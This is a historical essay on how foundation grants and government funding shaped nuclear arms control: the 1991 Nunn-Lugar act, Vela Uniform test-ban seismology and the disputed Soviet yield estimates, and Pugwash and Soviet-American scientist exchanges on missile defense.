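Carter and his Harvard colleagues had meanwhile finished a study called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. It described how the Soviet military controlled its warheads and how that control might fail if republics seceded or civil order collapsed. It recommended an American program to assist whatever states emerged. "We had the study but not yet the audience of people in power," Carter said later.

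On Tuesday 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn, Lugar and their aides. Carter presented the findings, and the visitors learned that three of the aides, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs, were already working on a similar plan. When the others left, Carter stayed with the three aides to draft a bill.

On Thursday Nunn and Lugar hosted a breakfast for sixteen senators from both parties, where Carter repeated his briefing. The senators then bargained over their support, and some of their requests had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. The group agreed to propose two separate amendments, one providing $500 million for dealing with the weapons and the other $200 million for humanitarian aid. Nunn and Lugar made their case in the *Washington Post* the next day.

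The Senate took up the amendments on Monday 25 November. The nuclear amendment was narrower than the plan that had failed. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, said the drafters had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and workers. It would let the president move up to $500 million from existing defense accounts, about a sixth of one percent of the defense budget, but would not require him to spend any of it. He would first have to certify that the recipient was committed to six things, including putting its own money into the work, letting Americans verify the weapons' destruction and keeping its arms control agreements. Joseph Biden of Delaware thought these conditions illogical. He argued that the United States should take any chance to get rid of the Soviet arsenal, whatever other disputes it had with Moscow.

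The Senate voted on 25 November, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), though Carter and Perry's 1999 book dates the vote to 28 November, Thanksgiving Day. The senators also approved the emergency airlift of food and medicine that day, which is why the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* gives the larger sum. The House agreed within days, and President George H. W. Bush signed the act, with $400 million for the weapons program, on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

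### Would Congress have acted anyway?

The best evidence for the Harvard study's influence is the amendment's wording. One of its opening findings names three dangers: that the weapons might end up under new governments in ways that made them unsafe, that someone might seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how might leave Soviet territory. Nunn read out the same three dangers in the debate and credited them to the study. The phrase "seizure, theft, sale, or use of nuclear weapons or components" appears in both the study and the amendment, and it went from one to the other in less than a week.

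But the findings are only the preamble. The amendment mainly paid for help with transporting, storing and destroying weapons, which was already in the plan that Nunn and Aspin had withdrawn. President Bush had also proposed cooperating with Gorbachev on these tasks. The study gave senators a sharper account of why the program was urgent, and probably a better argument for voters, but they did not need it to come up with the program.

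Nunn had worried about the control of nuclear weapons since 1975, when he visited American nuclear bases in Germany and a guard slipped him a note asking him to come by the barracks. There he learned that some of the men guarding the weapons were on drugs, and he went to see the secretary of defense as soon as he landed in Washington. In the early 1980s he asked the general in charge of the Strategic Air Command whether either superpower could tell who had fired a single missile at it. He was told that the United States could do so fairly well and the Soviet Union much less well. This alarmed Nunn, because Moscow might blame Washington for a Chinese missile. He concluded that each side had a stake in how well the other managed its forces, which is close to the idea that Steinbruner and his colleagues later called cooperative security.

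Soskis points out that the failed proposal serves as a kind of scientific control. Congress rejected one plan, a few senators met Carter, and Congress passed a similar plan. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had known, and Nunn said in 1995 that the report had "an astounding effect." But other things besides Carter's briefing changed between 13 and 25 November. The second plan had a respected Republican sponsor, left out the housing and factory conversion, and could be debated openly in the Senate. Robert Dole, the Republican leader, also hoped that a large vote would stop what he said was unfair criticism of Bush for helping foreigners. A narrower bill with Lugar's name on it would surely have done better than the first one even without Carter's briefing, though perhaps it would not have passed by 86 to 8.

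Soviet officials had also been asking for help. Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators in late October that his country had neither the facilities nor the money to dismantle its weapons safely. Ted Stevens, a Republican from Alaska, said in the debate that this was why he had come to support action. Lugar wrote in 1999 that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the act. Other senators mentioned the intelligence agencies and American ambassadors. The timing weakens the case that Mikhailov was the deciding influence, because the first proposal collapsed about three weeks after his presentation. But more visitors arrived in November, including Andrei Kokoshin and Sergei Rogov from the Moscow institute in Carnegie's consortium, a connection that foundation money had also helped to build.

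Sara Kutchesfahani's 2010 doctoral thesis, which Soskis quotes at length, treats all of these people as one epistemic community. In her account, the community formed in the months after the coup, framed the weapons as a threat to American security, and spread that idea through meetings until Nunn and Lugar took it to Congress. One participant she interviewed said, "None of this would have happened without Russian involvement." Her account shows clearly how the Americans and Russians tried to persuade the same senators, but it is less useful for judging what the grants achieved. Because she counts Russian officials as members, the community could have been decisive even if the foundations' grantees were not. Soskis also doubts her claim that the visitors changed the argument from humanitarian aid to national security, because American researchers were already making the security argument.

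The grants may also have paid for work that would have happened without them. Carter had a post at Harvard and Perry one at Stanford, and both men would have kept studying Soviet weapons. Soskis could not establish how much the Harvard study depended on foundation money. Carl Robichaud, a program officer at Carnegie, believed that without philanthropy the program would have come much later, if at all (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014*, 2014). However, Carnegie is one of the foundations that would get the credit. Soskis is more cautious and thinks that Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

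This seems right, and the debate suggests how long the delay would have been. Congress was about to adjourn. When Robert Byrd, chair of the Appropriations Committee, asked whether the matter could wait, Nunn replied that he did not know whether they could accomplish the same things in February or March. So the foundations probably brought the law forward by at least three months, and by longer if opposition to Soviet aid had hardened during the 1992 election year.

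### What had to exist beforehand

Nunn and Aspin withdrew their proposal six days before Carter's briefing. That was far too little time to commission a study of the Soviet nuclear command system, but the Harvard team had started early enough to have one ready. A 2016 article from the Commonwealth Club of California traces the approach to a team from Harvard and Stanford, funded mainly by Carnegie, in 1990 and 1991. Few politicians then expected the Soviet Union to disappear, and a funder who waited for Congress to show interest would have been too late.

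The senators also had to trust the researchers. According to one of Kutchesfahani's interviewees, who had worked on the Harvard study and later joined the National Security Council, Carter did not go to the meeting to pitch a particular program. Nunn was looking for ways to deal with a problem that already worried him, and he found several in the study. The interviewee thought the research and the senators might never have come together without their existing relationships. Carnegie had been funding those relationships since 1983, through dinners and seminars that had no visible result for years.

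Another interviewee called Hamburg the "principal instigator" of the meeting with Nunn and Lugar, and others stressed how much people trusted him. He was not promoting a bill or defending his own research, but he knew both the senators and the scholars and could tell which of them needed to meet that week. Most foundation presidents leave such decisions to their grantees. Under another foundation president, the same grants may well have produced the same study but no meeting.

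### Putting the program to work

The program started slowly after the act passed, for which Nunn gave three reasons. The Bush administration had not asked for it and was rather cool towards it. Congress had provided no new money, so the Pentagon had to cut something else for every dollar it spent. And the new governments in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were in no condition to make hard decisions.

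In March 1992 Nunn and Lugar went to Russia and Ukraine with two other senators, and took Carter, Perry and Hamburg along. Carnegie helped pay for the trip. When they returned, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to extend the program to factory conversion, environmental cleanup and housing for officers, all of which they had dropped from the first act to get it passed.

After Bill Clinton became president in 1993, several people who had promoted the program took charge of it. Perry and Carter went to the Pentagon, where Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for Nunn-Lugar. Laura Holgate, who had been Carter's assistant at Harvard, later ran the program as a deputy assistant secretary, according to the Department of Defense. Having officials who had wanted the program from the start helped with the first of Nunn's difficulties. It also meant that those best placed to report on the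 program's progress had proposed it themselves.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the 1990s that the program had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy and had done relatively little to destroy weapons. It singled out factory conversion and officers' housing as projects that did little or nothing to prevent proliferation. Both were added after the trip Carnegie had subsidised, so the foundation has some responsibility for the projects that outside critics liked least, as well as for the program's creation.

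The early results were better than Cato allowed, though, and the later ones much better. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. By December 2009, according to figures from Lugar, the program had accounted for:

- 7,514 nuclear warheads
- 768 intercontinental ballistic missiles and 498 of their launch sites
- 651 submarine-launched missiles and 32 nuclear submarines
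- 155 bombers
- 960 metric tons of chemical weapons

The Lugar Center's *Lugar Attends Pentagon Ceremony to Mark 25th Nunn-Lugar Anniversary* raises the total to more than 7,600 warheads and more than 4,000 tons of chemical agents by 2016. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* puts the cost of the first seven years at under $3 billion, less than the United States spent on missile defense research in a single year at the time.

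Some of these weapons would have been destroyed without American help. Gorbachev had already promised to destroy most of his short-range nuclear weapons, and the START treaty of 1991 required cuts in the long-range ones. But Biden told the Senate that, according to one of Gorbachev's aides, the Soviet military would need forty years to dismantle the arsenal with the means it had. American money and equipment shortened that time considerably.

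The value of the months that the foundations saved is harder to judge, because the Pentagon did so little in the first year or two. Soskis argues that speed mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union was about to break up. Nunn answered complaints about the delay by saying that the program worked even before the money was spent, because Russian officials paid more attention to their own weapons when they knew that Americans cared and that funds were coming. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on the word of the program's principal author.

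## Government money for test-ban verification science

In test-ban verification, governments wanted expertise before many people had it, whereas Ashton Carter and his colleagues had finished their study of Soviet warheads before most senators knew they wanted one. In 1958 the American, British and Soviet governments wanted to know whether scientists could detect a secret nuclear test. Very few people were working on the hardest part of that question, which was how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States responded by funding research, and by 1987 the Defense Department had spent more than $460 million on the seismology of nuclear testing, about a hundred times what the Ford Foundation spent to start its university centers.

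Public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed both superpowers towards a test ban. American negotiators would not sign one without a way to catch violations. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that a ban was a political matter that technical experts could not settle, but in May 1958 he agreed to let them try.

### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the atmosphere and the ocean, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deeply buried test gives off only seismic waves, and the experts had measurements from only one such test, the 1.7-kiloton American explosion Rainier.

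At first they had only one method for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground should drop first. A station therefore had to record the beginning of the wave clearly, so the number of stations needed depended on how small a test the governments wanted to detect.

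The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a version of this plan.

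Soviet experts expected the other 10 percent to amount to about 20 unidentified events a year, and the Americans expected about 100 (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The Western delegates wanted an on-site inspection of each one. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission, in which each member had a veto, to decide case by case. The conference ended without settling the question.

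### The same data, two answers

In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests in Nevada, and the new measurements made the Geneva plan look too optimistic. American diplomats reported in January 1959 that Penney's system would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons. Seismologists and physicists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to argue about the system's limits.

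The American and Soviet teams disagreed mainly about magnitude. Seismologists measure the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds of a wave, correct it for distance and put it on a logarithmic scale, on which one whole unit means a tenfold difference in motion. A formula then converts magnitude (M) into yield (Y), the energy of the explosion in kilotons. The American team fitted the Nevada data with M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet team excluded some stations as unreliable, recalculated others and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

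For a one-kiloton test, the first formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the second 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so this gap greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes at least as strong as the test. The American estimate was 25,000 a year, and the Soviet delegation's final estimate was 3,000.

The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), found that each scientist's position at this meeting matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed about whether a test ban was wise. Hans Bethe wanted a ban and Albert Latter of RAND did not, yet both defended Latter's theory that a tester could muffle an explosion as much as 300-fold by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Barth saw nothing in the records to suggest that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith. There were so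 few measurements that scientists could honestly interpret them in the way that suited their governments.

Both sides had relied on the direction of the first motion, which proved a poor guide because background noise often hides the start of the wave. But the Americans' pessimistic estimates were further off. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at roughly zero.

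### Project Vela Uniform

The American government had meanwhile asked a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve detection. The panel's March 1959 report proposed more instruments at each station, modern equipment for 100 to 200 existing stations worldwide, and a large increase in basic research. It outlined budgets of about $18 million a year for this work, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions.

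Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a field that depended on a handful of dedicated people, many of whom had instruments too crude to do much more than time the arrival of waves. Robert Wallace, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, recalled in *Earthquakes, Minerals and Me* (1996) that some called it "a cottage industry."

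In September 1959 the Pentagon assigned the program to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which called the seismic part Vela Uniform. Berkner's panel got the research budget it had asked for, which is unusual for an expert panel. Richards and Zavales confirm that Congress appropriated the recommended amount and that the agencies spent it. According to Barth, government funding for seismology increased more than thirty-fold.

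The best-known project this money paid for was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built in the early 1960s. It had 123 stations at first, most of them outside the United States and many at universities interested in seismology. Each had the same six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow ones, along with a crystal clock and a device that printed a calibration pulse at the start and end of every record. This let scientists directly compare records from Bolivia and Norway, for example, which had seldom been possible before. A central office microfilmed the records and distributed copies.

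*The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a National Academies review by an expert panel in the mid-1970s, gives the network's cost up to 1967. The Pentagon's Vela Uniform program contributed about $9 million, American institutions more than $2.7 million and foreign institutions perhaps more than $6.5 million. So the Pentagon paid about half, and host institutions that wanted a modern observatory paid most of the rest.

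Vela cost much more than the network. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the program had spent $202 million on seismology by 1970, much of it on building and running large arrays of instruments. Universities received about $6 million a year until 1983, which was more than Ford's whole appropriation for arms control centers in 1973.

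### What the money did for seismology

Universities trained many more seismologists within a few years, and several departments, including Columbia's Lamont observatory, began working on how to identify explosions. Seismologists solved the problem by comparing two kinds of wave. Body waves travel through the Earth's deep interior and arrive first, while surface waves travel along the outside. An explosion pushes in all directions for an instant, but an earthquake is a slower slip along a fault and produces much stronger surface waves.

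An earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times as large as those of an explosion with body waves of the same size. The difference can be much greater. A bomb the United States exploded in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had a surface-wave magnitude of only 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have measured about 6.1. The standard network could make this comparison for events around the world down to a body-wave magnitude of about 4.5. Depth and location were enough to identify about 90 percent of events that size as earthquakes, since a bomb cannot be buried 30 kilometres down, and comparing the waves was enough to classify the rest.

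The same records changed the rest of earth science. Seismologists located three to five times as many earthquakes as before, and more precisely. The epicentres fell in narrow belts along the edges of the plates that make up the Earth's surface. Researchers also used the seismic waves to work out which way each fault had moved. About 20 percent of their earlier results had been inconsistent, compared with fewer than 1 percent from the new records. The new results showed that the sea floor was moving as the new theory of plate tectonics predicted.

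Vela also supplied staff to other programs. A Geological Survey group in Denver had studied the Earth's crust for Vela because the crust distorts signals from distant tests. As the project wound down, the group moved to California in 1965 and 1966 and became a core of the national earthquake research program.

The effect of all this on the test ban is harder to judge. Vela's researchers found that earlier estimates of earthquakes in the Soviet Union had been much too high, which left perhaps 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. In August 1962 American negotiators said they would accept fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 they had been demanding, and later that year they suggested 8 to 10. This is fairly direct evidence of influence, because the negotiators lowered their demand after the seismologists lowered their estimate. But Khrushchev offered only two or three inspections,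 and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Opposition in the Senate would probably have defeated a complete ban in any case.

The comparison of body and surface waves came just too late to affect that decision. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though the Geneva network was never built. Even the cavity theory looked less threatening after Vela's engineers tried to test it. They planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in a year for $3.2 million, but by 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging.

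The partial ban helped protect the research budget. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions, one of which was that the United States get better at detecting violations. This gave military leaders who distrusted arms control a reason to keep funding verification science.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could detect an explosion that size from anywhere in the world. But to check compliance, American analysts had to measure its yield from outside the Soviet Union, using a formula based mostly on tests in Nevada.

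The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, whereas the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cooler and lets more through. A bomb of a given size therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known of the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula put the yield of an 80-kiloton test in the Aleutians at 300 kilotons.

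Formulas that seismologists later published for the two sites show how large the error could be. In Nevada, magnitude is about 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, and at the Soviet site it is about 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kilotons, three times the legal limit. (The constants that the government actually used are classified, so this is only an illustration.)

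When both countries began observing the limit in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring center reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the center's own scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. But the panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to risk underestimating a Soviet test. In the illustration above, half the correction would still make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 265 kilotons.

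This caution had political consequences. Between 1981 and 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) show in *The Politics of Verification* that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests were still estimated at above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

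Officials also misdescribed that error to Congress. They called the method accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being measured at more than 600, so a government that cheated could not count on a low measurement. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining several kinds of wave. If three independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, together they are accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

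University seismologists objected in public. Lynn Sykes of Columbia started out studying natural earthquakes, moved gradually into test monitoring, and took part in at least five congressional hearings in the 1980s. In the Columbia University interview *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalled resistance from very conservative officials, particularly at the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, which had built up the field.

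The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurement with CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes it. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment similarly concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for it.

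The choice of method mattered because CORRTEX works only if the host country announces the test and lets foreigners drill next to it, so it cannot detect secret tests. In 1988, a deputy assistant secretary of defense who had just left office said that some officials who opposed a complete test ban saw this as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on verifying a ban.

The two governments tried the method at each other's test sites that summer. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States in violation. Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, estimated 140 kilotons.

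Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismology departments, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had helped set up private seismic stations in the Soviet Union in 1986. Both had a stake in the answer, but other evidence supports their case on the yields. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past explosions, and seismic estimates for the four that an array in Norway had recorded well were within 30 percent of the published figures. In 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge to a statement that "past evidence suggested" violations, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

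The seismologists won the argument about evidence, but it took most of a decade, and the final agreement included the cable method, which they thought unnecessary. They could not have won sooner. Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange data on past tests, which would have fixed the formula, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification partly because members doubted the measurements, so the data that could have removed their doubt did not arrive until 1988.

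### What government money cost

Scientists who took Vela money could still criticise the government. Paul Richards, at Columbia since 1971, listed the errors of government advisers in a 1996 paper that also acknowledged more than two decades of ARPA and Air Force funding. In February 2026 he gave a seminar at Princeton on what happens when policymakers reject a conclusion that technical experts hold strongly (Princeton University, 2026). University scientists had posts that did not depend on any one contract, and they could analyse the standard network's records without asking the Air Force for permission.

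Secrecy still limited outside critics, who had to show that the official estimates were wrong without seeing the constants in the official formula. After the Soviet Union supplied the yields of five past tests and agreed to their publication, the American government refused to release them, and a lawsuit to obtain them failed.

The funders' mission also determined which questions got money. Wallace recalled that when the Vela group joined the Geological Survey's earthquake work, the group's leader did not want seismology money going to geologists, although most of the data that explained the great Alaskan earthquake of 1964 had come from geologists. The two groups fought for years. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued something similar about oceanography, where the Navy was the main patron. The subtitle of her book, as quoted in the *Issues in Science and Technology* review "Exploring the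 Depths of Scientific Patronage," refers to how military funding shaped "What We Do and Don't Know" about the ocean.

Funding was also unsteady. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) warned that Vela was changing direction and cutting its support for basic research. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979 before recovering to $18 million in the early 1980s. The universities' $6 million a year held up better, but prices more than doubled over the period.

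The standard network nearly collapsed. It cost less than $1 million a year to run, but once it had served its purpose for Vela, the Pentagon stopped paying, and no civilian agency would cover the full cost. The National Science Foundation kept it running with $283,500 a year. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit from a technician, and the White House budget office had just rejected a request for more money.

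Something similar happened in the 1990s, when negotiators finally took up a complete ban. ARPA was spending most of its budget on computer systems, so Congress moved some money to an Air Force program for universities, worth $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996. The program's budget was in doubt every year, and many leading seismologists did not bother to apply. In 1997, a few months after governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Energy Department had $69.6 million for test-ban research at four national laboratories, divided among satellites, seismology and other methods. Outside researchers faced a large cut that year.

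No foundation could have replaced the government's money. A network of 123 identical stations was too expensive for the programs that Ford or Carnegie ran, and the work took decades. The scientists' best protection was that seismology had other uses, so people who had learned it by studying Soviet explosions could go on to study earthquakes, look for oil or teach.

### Students and inspectors today

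Most of the responsibility has since passed to the Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration also looks after American warheads. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the agency has committed $50 million over five years to nuclear security and nonproliferation research at two university consortia. Georgia Tech leads a group of 12 and the University of Tennessee leads a group of 15. Both work with the national laboratories, so students get to know their most likely future employers while still writing their theses.

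This comes to $10 million a year, or about $370,000 for each university. Alaska's share pays for two graduate students for the full five years, who work on detecting smaller explosions from farther away. The consortium money is a modest addition there, since the university's monitoring researchers have received nearly $50 million in defense contracts since 2008, according to UAF's *Geophysical Institute eligible for long-term defense research funding*. The contracts maintain instruments and staff, while the consortium grants are better suited to bringing in new people, because five years is long enough to finish a doctorate.

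Governments have done much less to train weapons inspectors, who mostly learned on the job. Some learned at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where diplomats, lawyers and scientists from dozens of countries negotiated the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. Many then moved to The Hague to set up the organisation that enforces it. Others learned in Iraq, where in the 1990s the United Nations sent teams of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile specialists to find what Saddam Hussein's government had hidden. Nobody had done such inspections before, and junior members learned from older colleagues in the field.

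The Geneva conference and the United Nations inspections in Iraq no longer produce inspectors. The conference has not completed a treaty since the test ban of 1996, and the United Nations ended its inspections in Iraq in 2007. The chemical weapons organisation and the International Atomic Energy Agency run their own courses, but chemical inspectors have often worked on contracts of about seven years and taken their experience with them when they left. Their work has also shifted from watching governments destroy declared stocks to investigating assassinations and battlefield attacks. Seismologists can maintain their skills between treaties by studying earthquakes, but inspectors have no equally close substitute for entering a suspected weapons plant.

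## Scientist exchanges with the Soviet Union

Nearly all the money described so far went to training Americans. An arms control treaty also needs people on the other side who can follow the technical argument and explain it to their own leaders. In the mid-1950s, Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy with anyone from the West. A few Western scientists set out to change that, first by inviting Soviet colleagues to conferences and, thirty years later, by installing seismometers near a Soviet test site. These efforts cost very little compared with Vela, and historians still disagree about how much they achieved.

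### Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, that called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, held the first such meeting in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a lodge. Eaton paid for it, and the conferences that followed kept the village's name.

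*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the conferences' leaders improvised the organisation. They chose the participants themselves, often on a colleague's recommendation. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. Working groups, added in 1961, let fewer people discuss details at length. Ideally, participants then went home and quietly passed on what they had learned to officials they knew.

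The Western organisers had to watch for manipulation by Moscow while critics at home called them communist stooges. They tried to protect themselves by inviting Westerners from both left and right, including some with government ties. Eaton made this harder because he was on friendly terms with Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and wanted to speak at the conferences. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) recounts that three of the organisers published a letter that fall listing the meetings he had paid for, and that Pugwash later gave him up as a sponsor.

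It then struggled to replace his money. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) quotes figures that the historian Paul Rubinson collected. In 1963 the American branch thought it needed $50,000 a year, but in most years it had about half that. The Pentagon was paying university seismologists as much every day and a half. The Ford Foundation began to help in 1965, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

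### The Study Group and missile defense

Paul Doty's Ford-funded committee at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, brought together only a handful of Americans and senior Soviet scientists, often the same ones each time. Pugwash meetings, by contrast, included a few Soviet scientists among delegates from many countries. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the group first met off the record for two weeks in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, organised the Soviet side. The last session was in Moscow in August 1975, after which the Ford grant ran out.

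The group's most important subject was missile defense. American arms controllers expected missile defenses to speed up the arms race. They also thought defenses would tempt both sides to fire first in a crisis, because a defense would work much better against the few missiles that survived a first strike than against a full attack. This was an odd argument to make to Soviet listeners, whose military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. American scientists nevertheless made the case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty, according to a 1989 article by Frank von Hippel.

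The talks persuaded at least one important participant. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study of whether such talks work, reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply skeptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to smaller meetings he had attended in between. The Study Group's first session, which covered anti-missile systems, was probably one of them.

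The Soviet government was slower to change its view. The Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson at their 1967 meeting that defense was moral and offense immoral.

That December the Study Group met for three days in Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* shows how close the Soviet side was to decision-makers. One participant, Aleksandr Shchukin, was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. The observers, who sat at the back and said nothing, included the first deputy defense minister, the General Staff officer responsible for disarmament and a KGB colonel with a post at the Academy.

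The Americans, too, had ties to their government. Officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency briefed them before they left, and *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that the officials thought the most useful result would be to bring Moscow to formal negotiations. An undersecretary of state advised them to keep their distance from the American embassy, even if it meant finding their own interpreter. One of the group, Henry Kissinger, was a White House consultant and would be running the negotiations a few years later.

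The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the confidential record of the meeting, reads in places like a seminar. Doty explained how each side, unsure what the other was building, assumed the worst and built more. Shchukin asked whether the Americans meant that missile defenses had caused them to put several warheads on one missile, and said that if so, he disagreed. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, replied that this was exactly what was happening in the United States. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why the Americans praised missiles hidden in submarines but worried about Soviet missiles on trucks. Rathjens said that other countries could count submarines while they were being built.

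Kapitsa called the Vietnam War a great gulf between the two sides, yet the talks went on. Kosygin had dismissed the idea of limiting missile defenses only months before, but the agenda the Soviet side proposed for the Moscow meeting included ways to reduce such defenses and keep them thin. The meeting therefore cannot have introduced the Soviet scientists to the idea, though the conversations of 1964 may have.

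It is much less certain that the scientists then changed their government's policy. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. The first is that Soviet technical advisers had all concluded by about 1970 that missile defense would not work, so the leaders gave up little by limiting it and would have signed even without the American argument about stability. The second, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista favours, is that some of the leaders' advisers were still optimistic about missile defense, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. Soviet diplomats did use the American argument during the negotiations, but they may have done so only because the Americans would understand it.

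The guest list from December 1967 slightly supports the second explanation. A deputy minister and a general who dealt with disarmament attended, so the argument could reach the Soviet defense establishment without the scientists meeting Brezhnev. But Shchukin also heard the argument and disputed it.

A doctoral student in the history of arms control warned Rani against choosing a case for its good outcome. Rani answered that the study was meant to show how much such talks can achieve at their best. That is a fair use of the case, but a funder can't learn from it how often such talks fail.

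### Velikhov's committee

The Study Group had no direct successor until 1980, when the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on international security and arms control. Doty was again among the founders. Its members met Soviet scientists once or twice a year and could advise the American government on what might be possible. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control* (1982) describes a three-day meeting in Moscow that October. The twelve Americans included Doty, Richard Garwin and David Hamburg. The Soviet Academy's group had a new chairman, Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who knew his American colleagues well.

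In March 1983 President Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield and asked the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to make them obsolete. Velikhov, Sagdeev and two others formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which sent its first letter to the Federation of American Scientists, a small group founded by Manhattan Project veterans. Von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, describes the exchange in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). The Soviet scientists wrote that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defense was futile, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The federation said no and sent a delegation to Moscow in November.

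The letter is valuable evidence about the 1960s because it comes from the people the Americans had supposedly persuaded. But the writers also wanted something, and reminding the Americans of their earlier success was a good way to get it.

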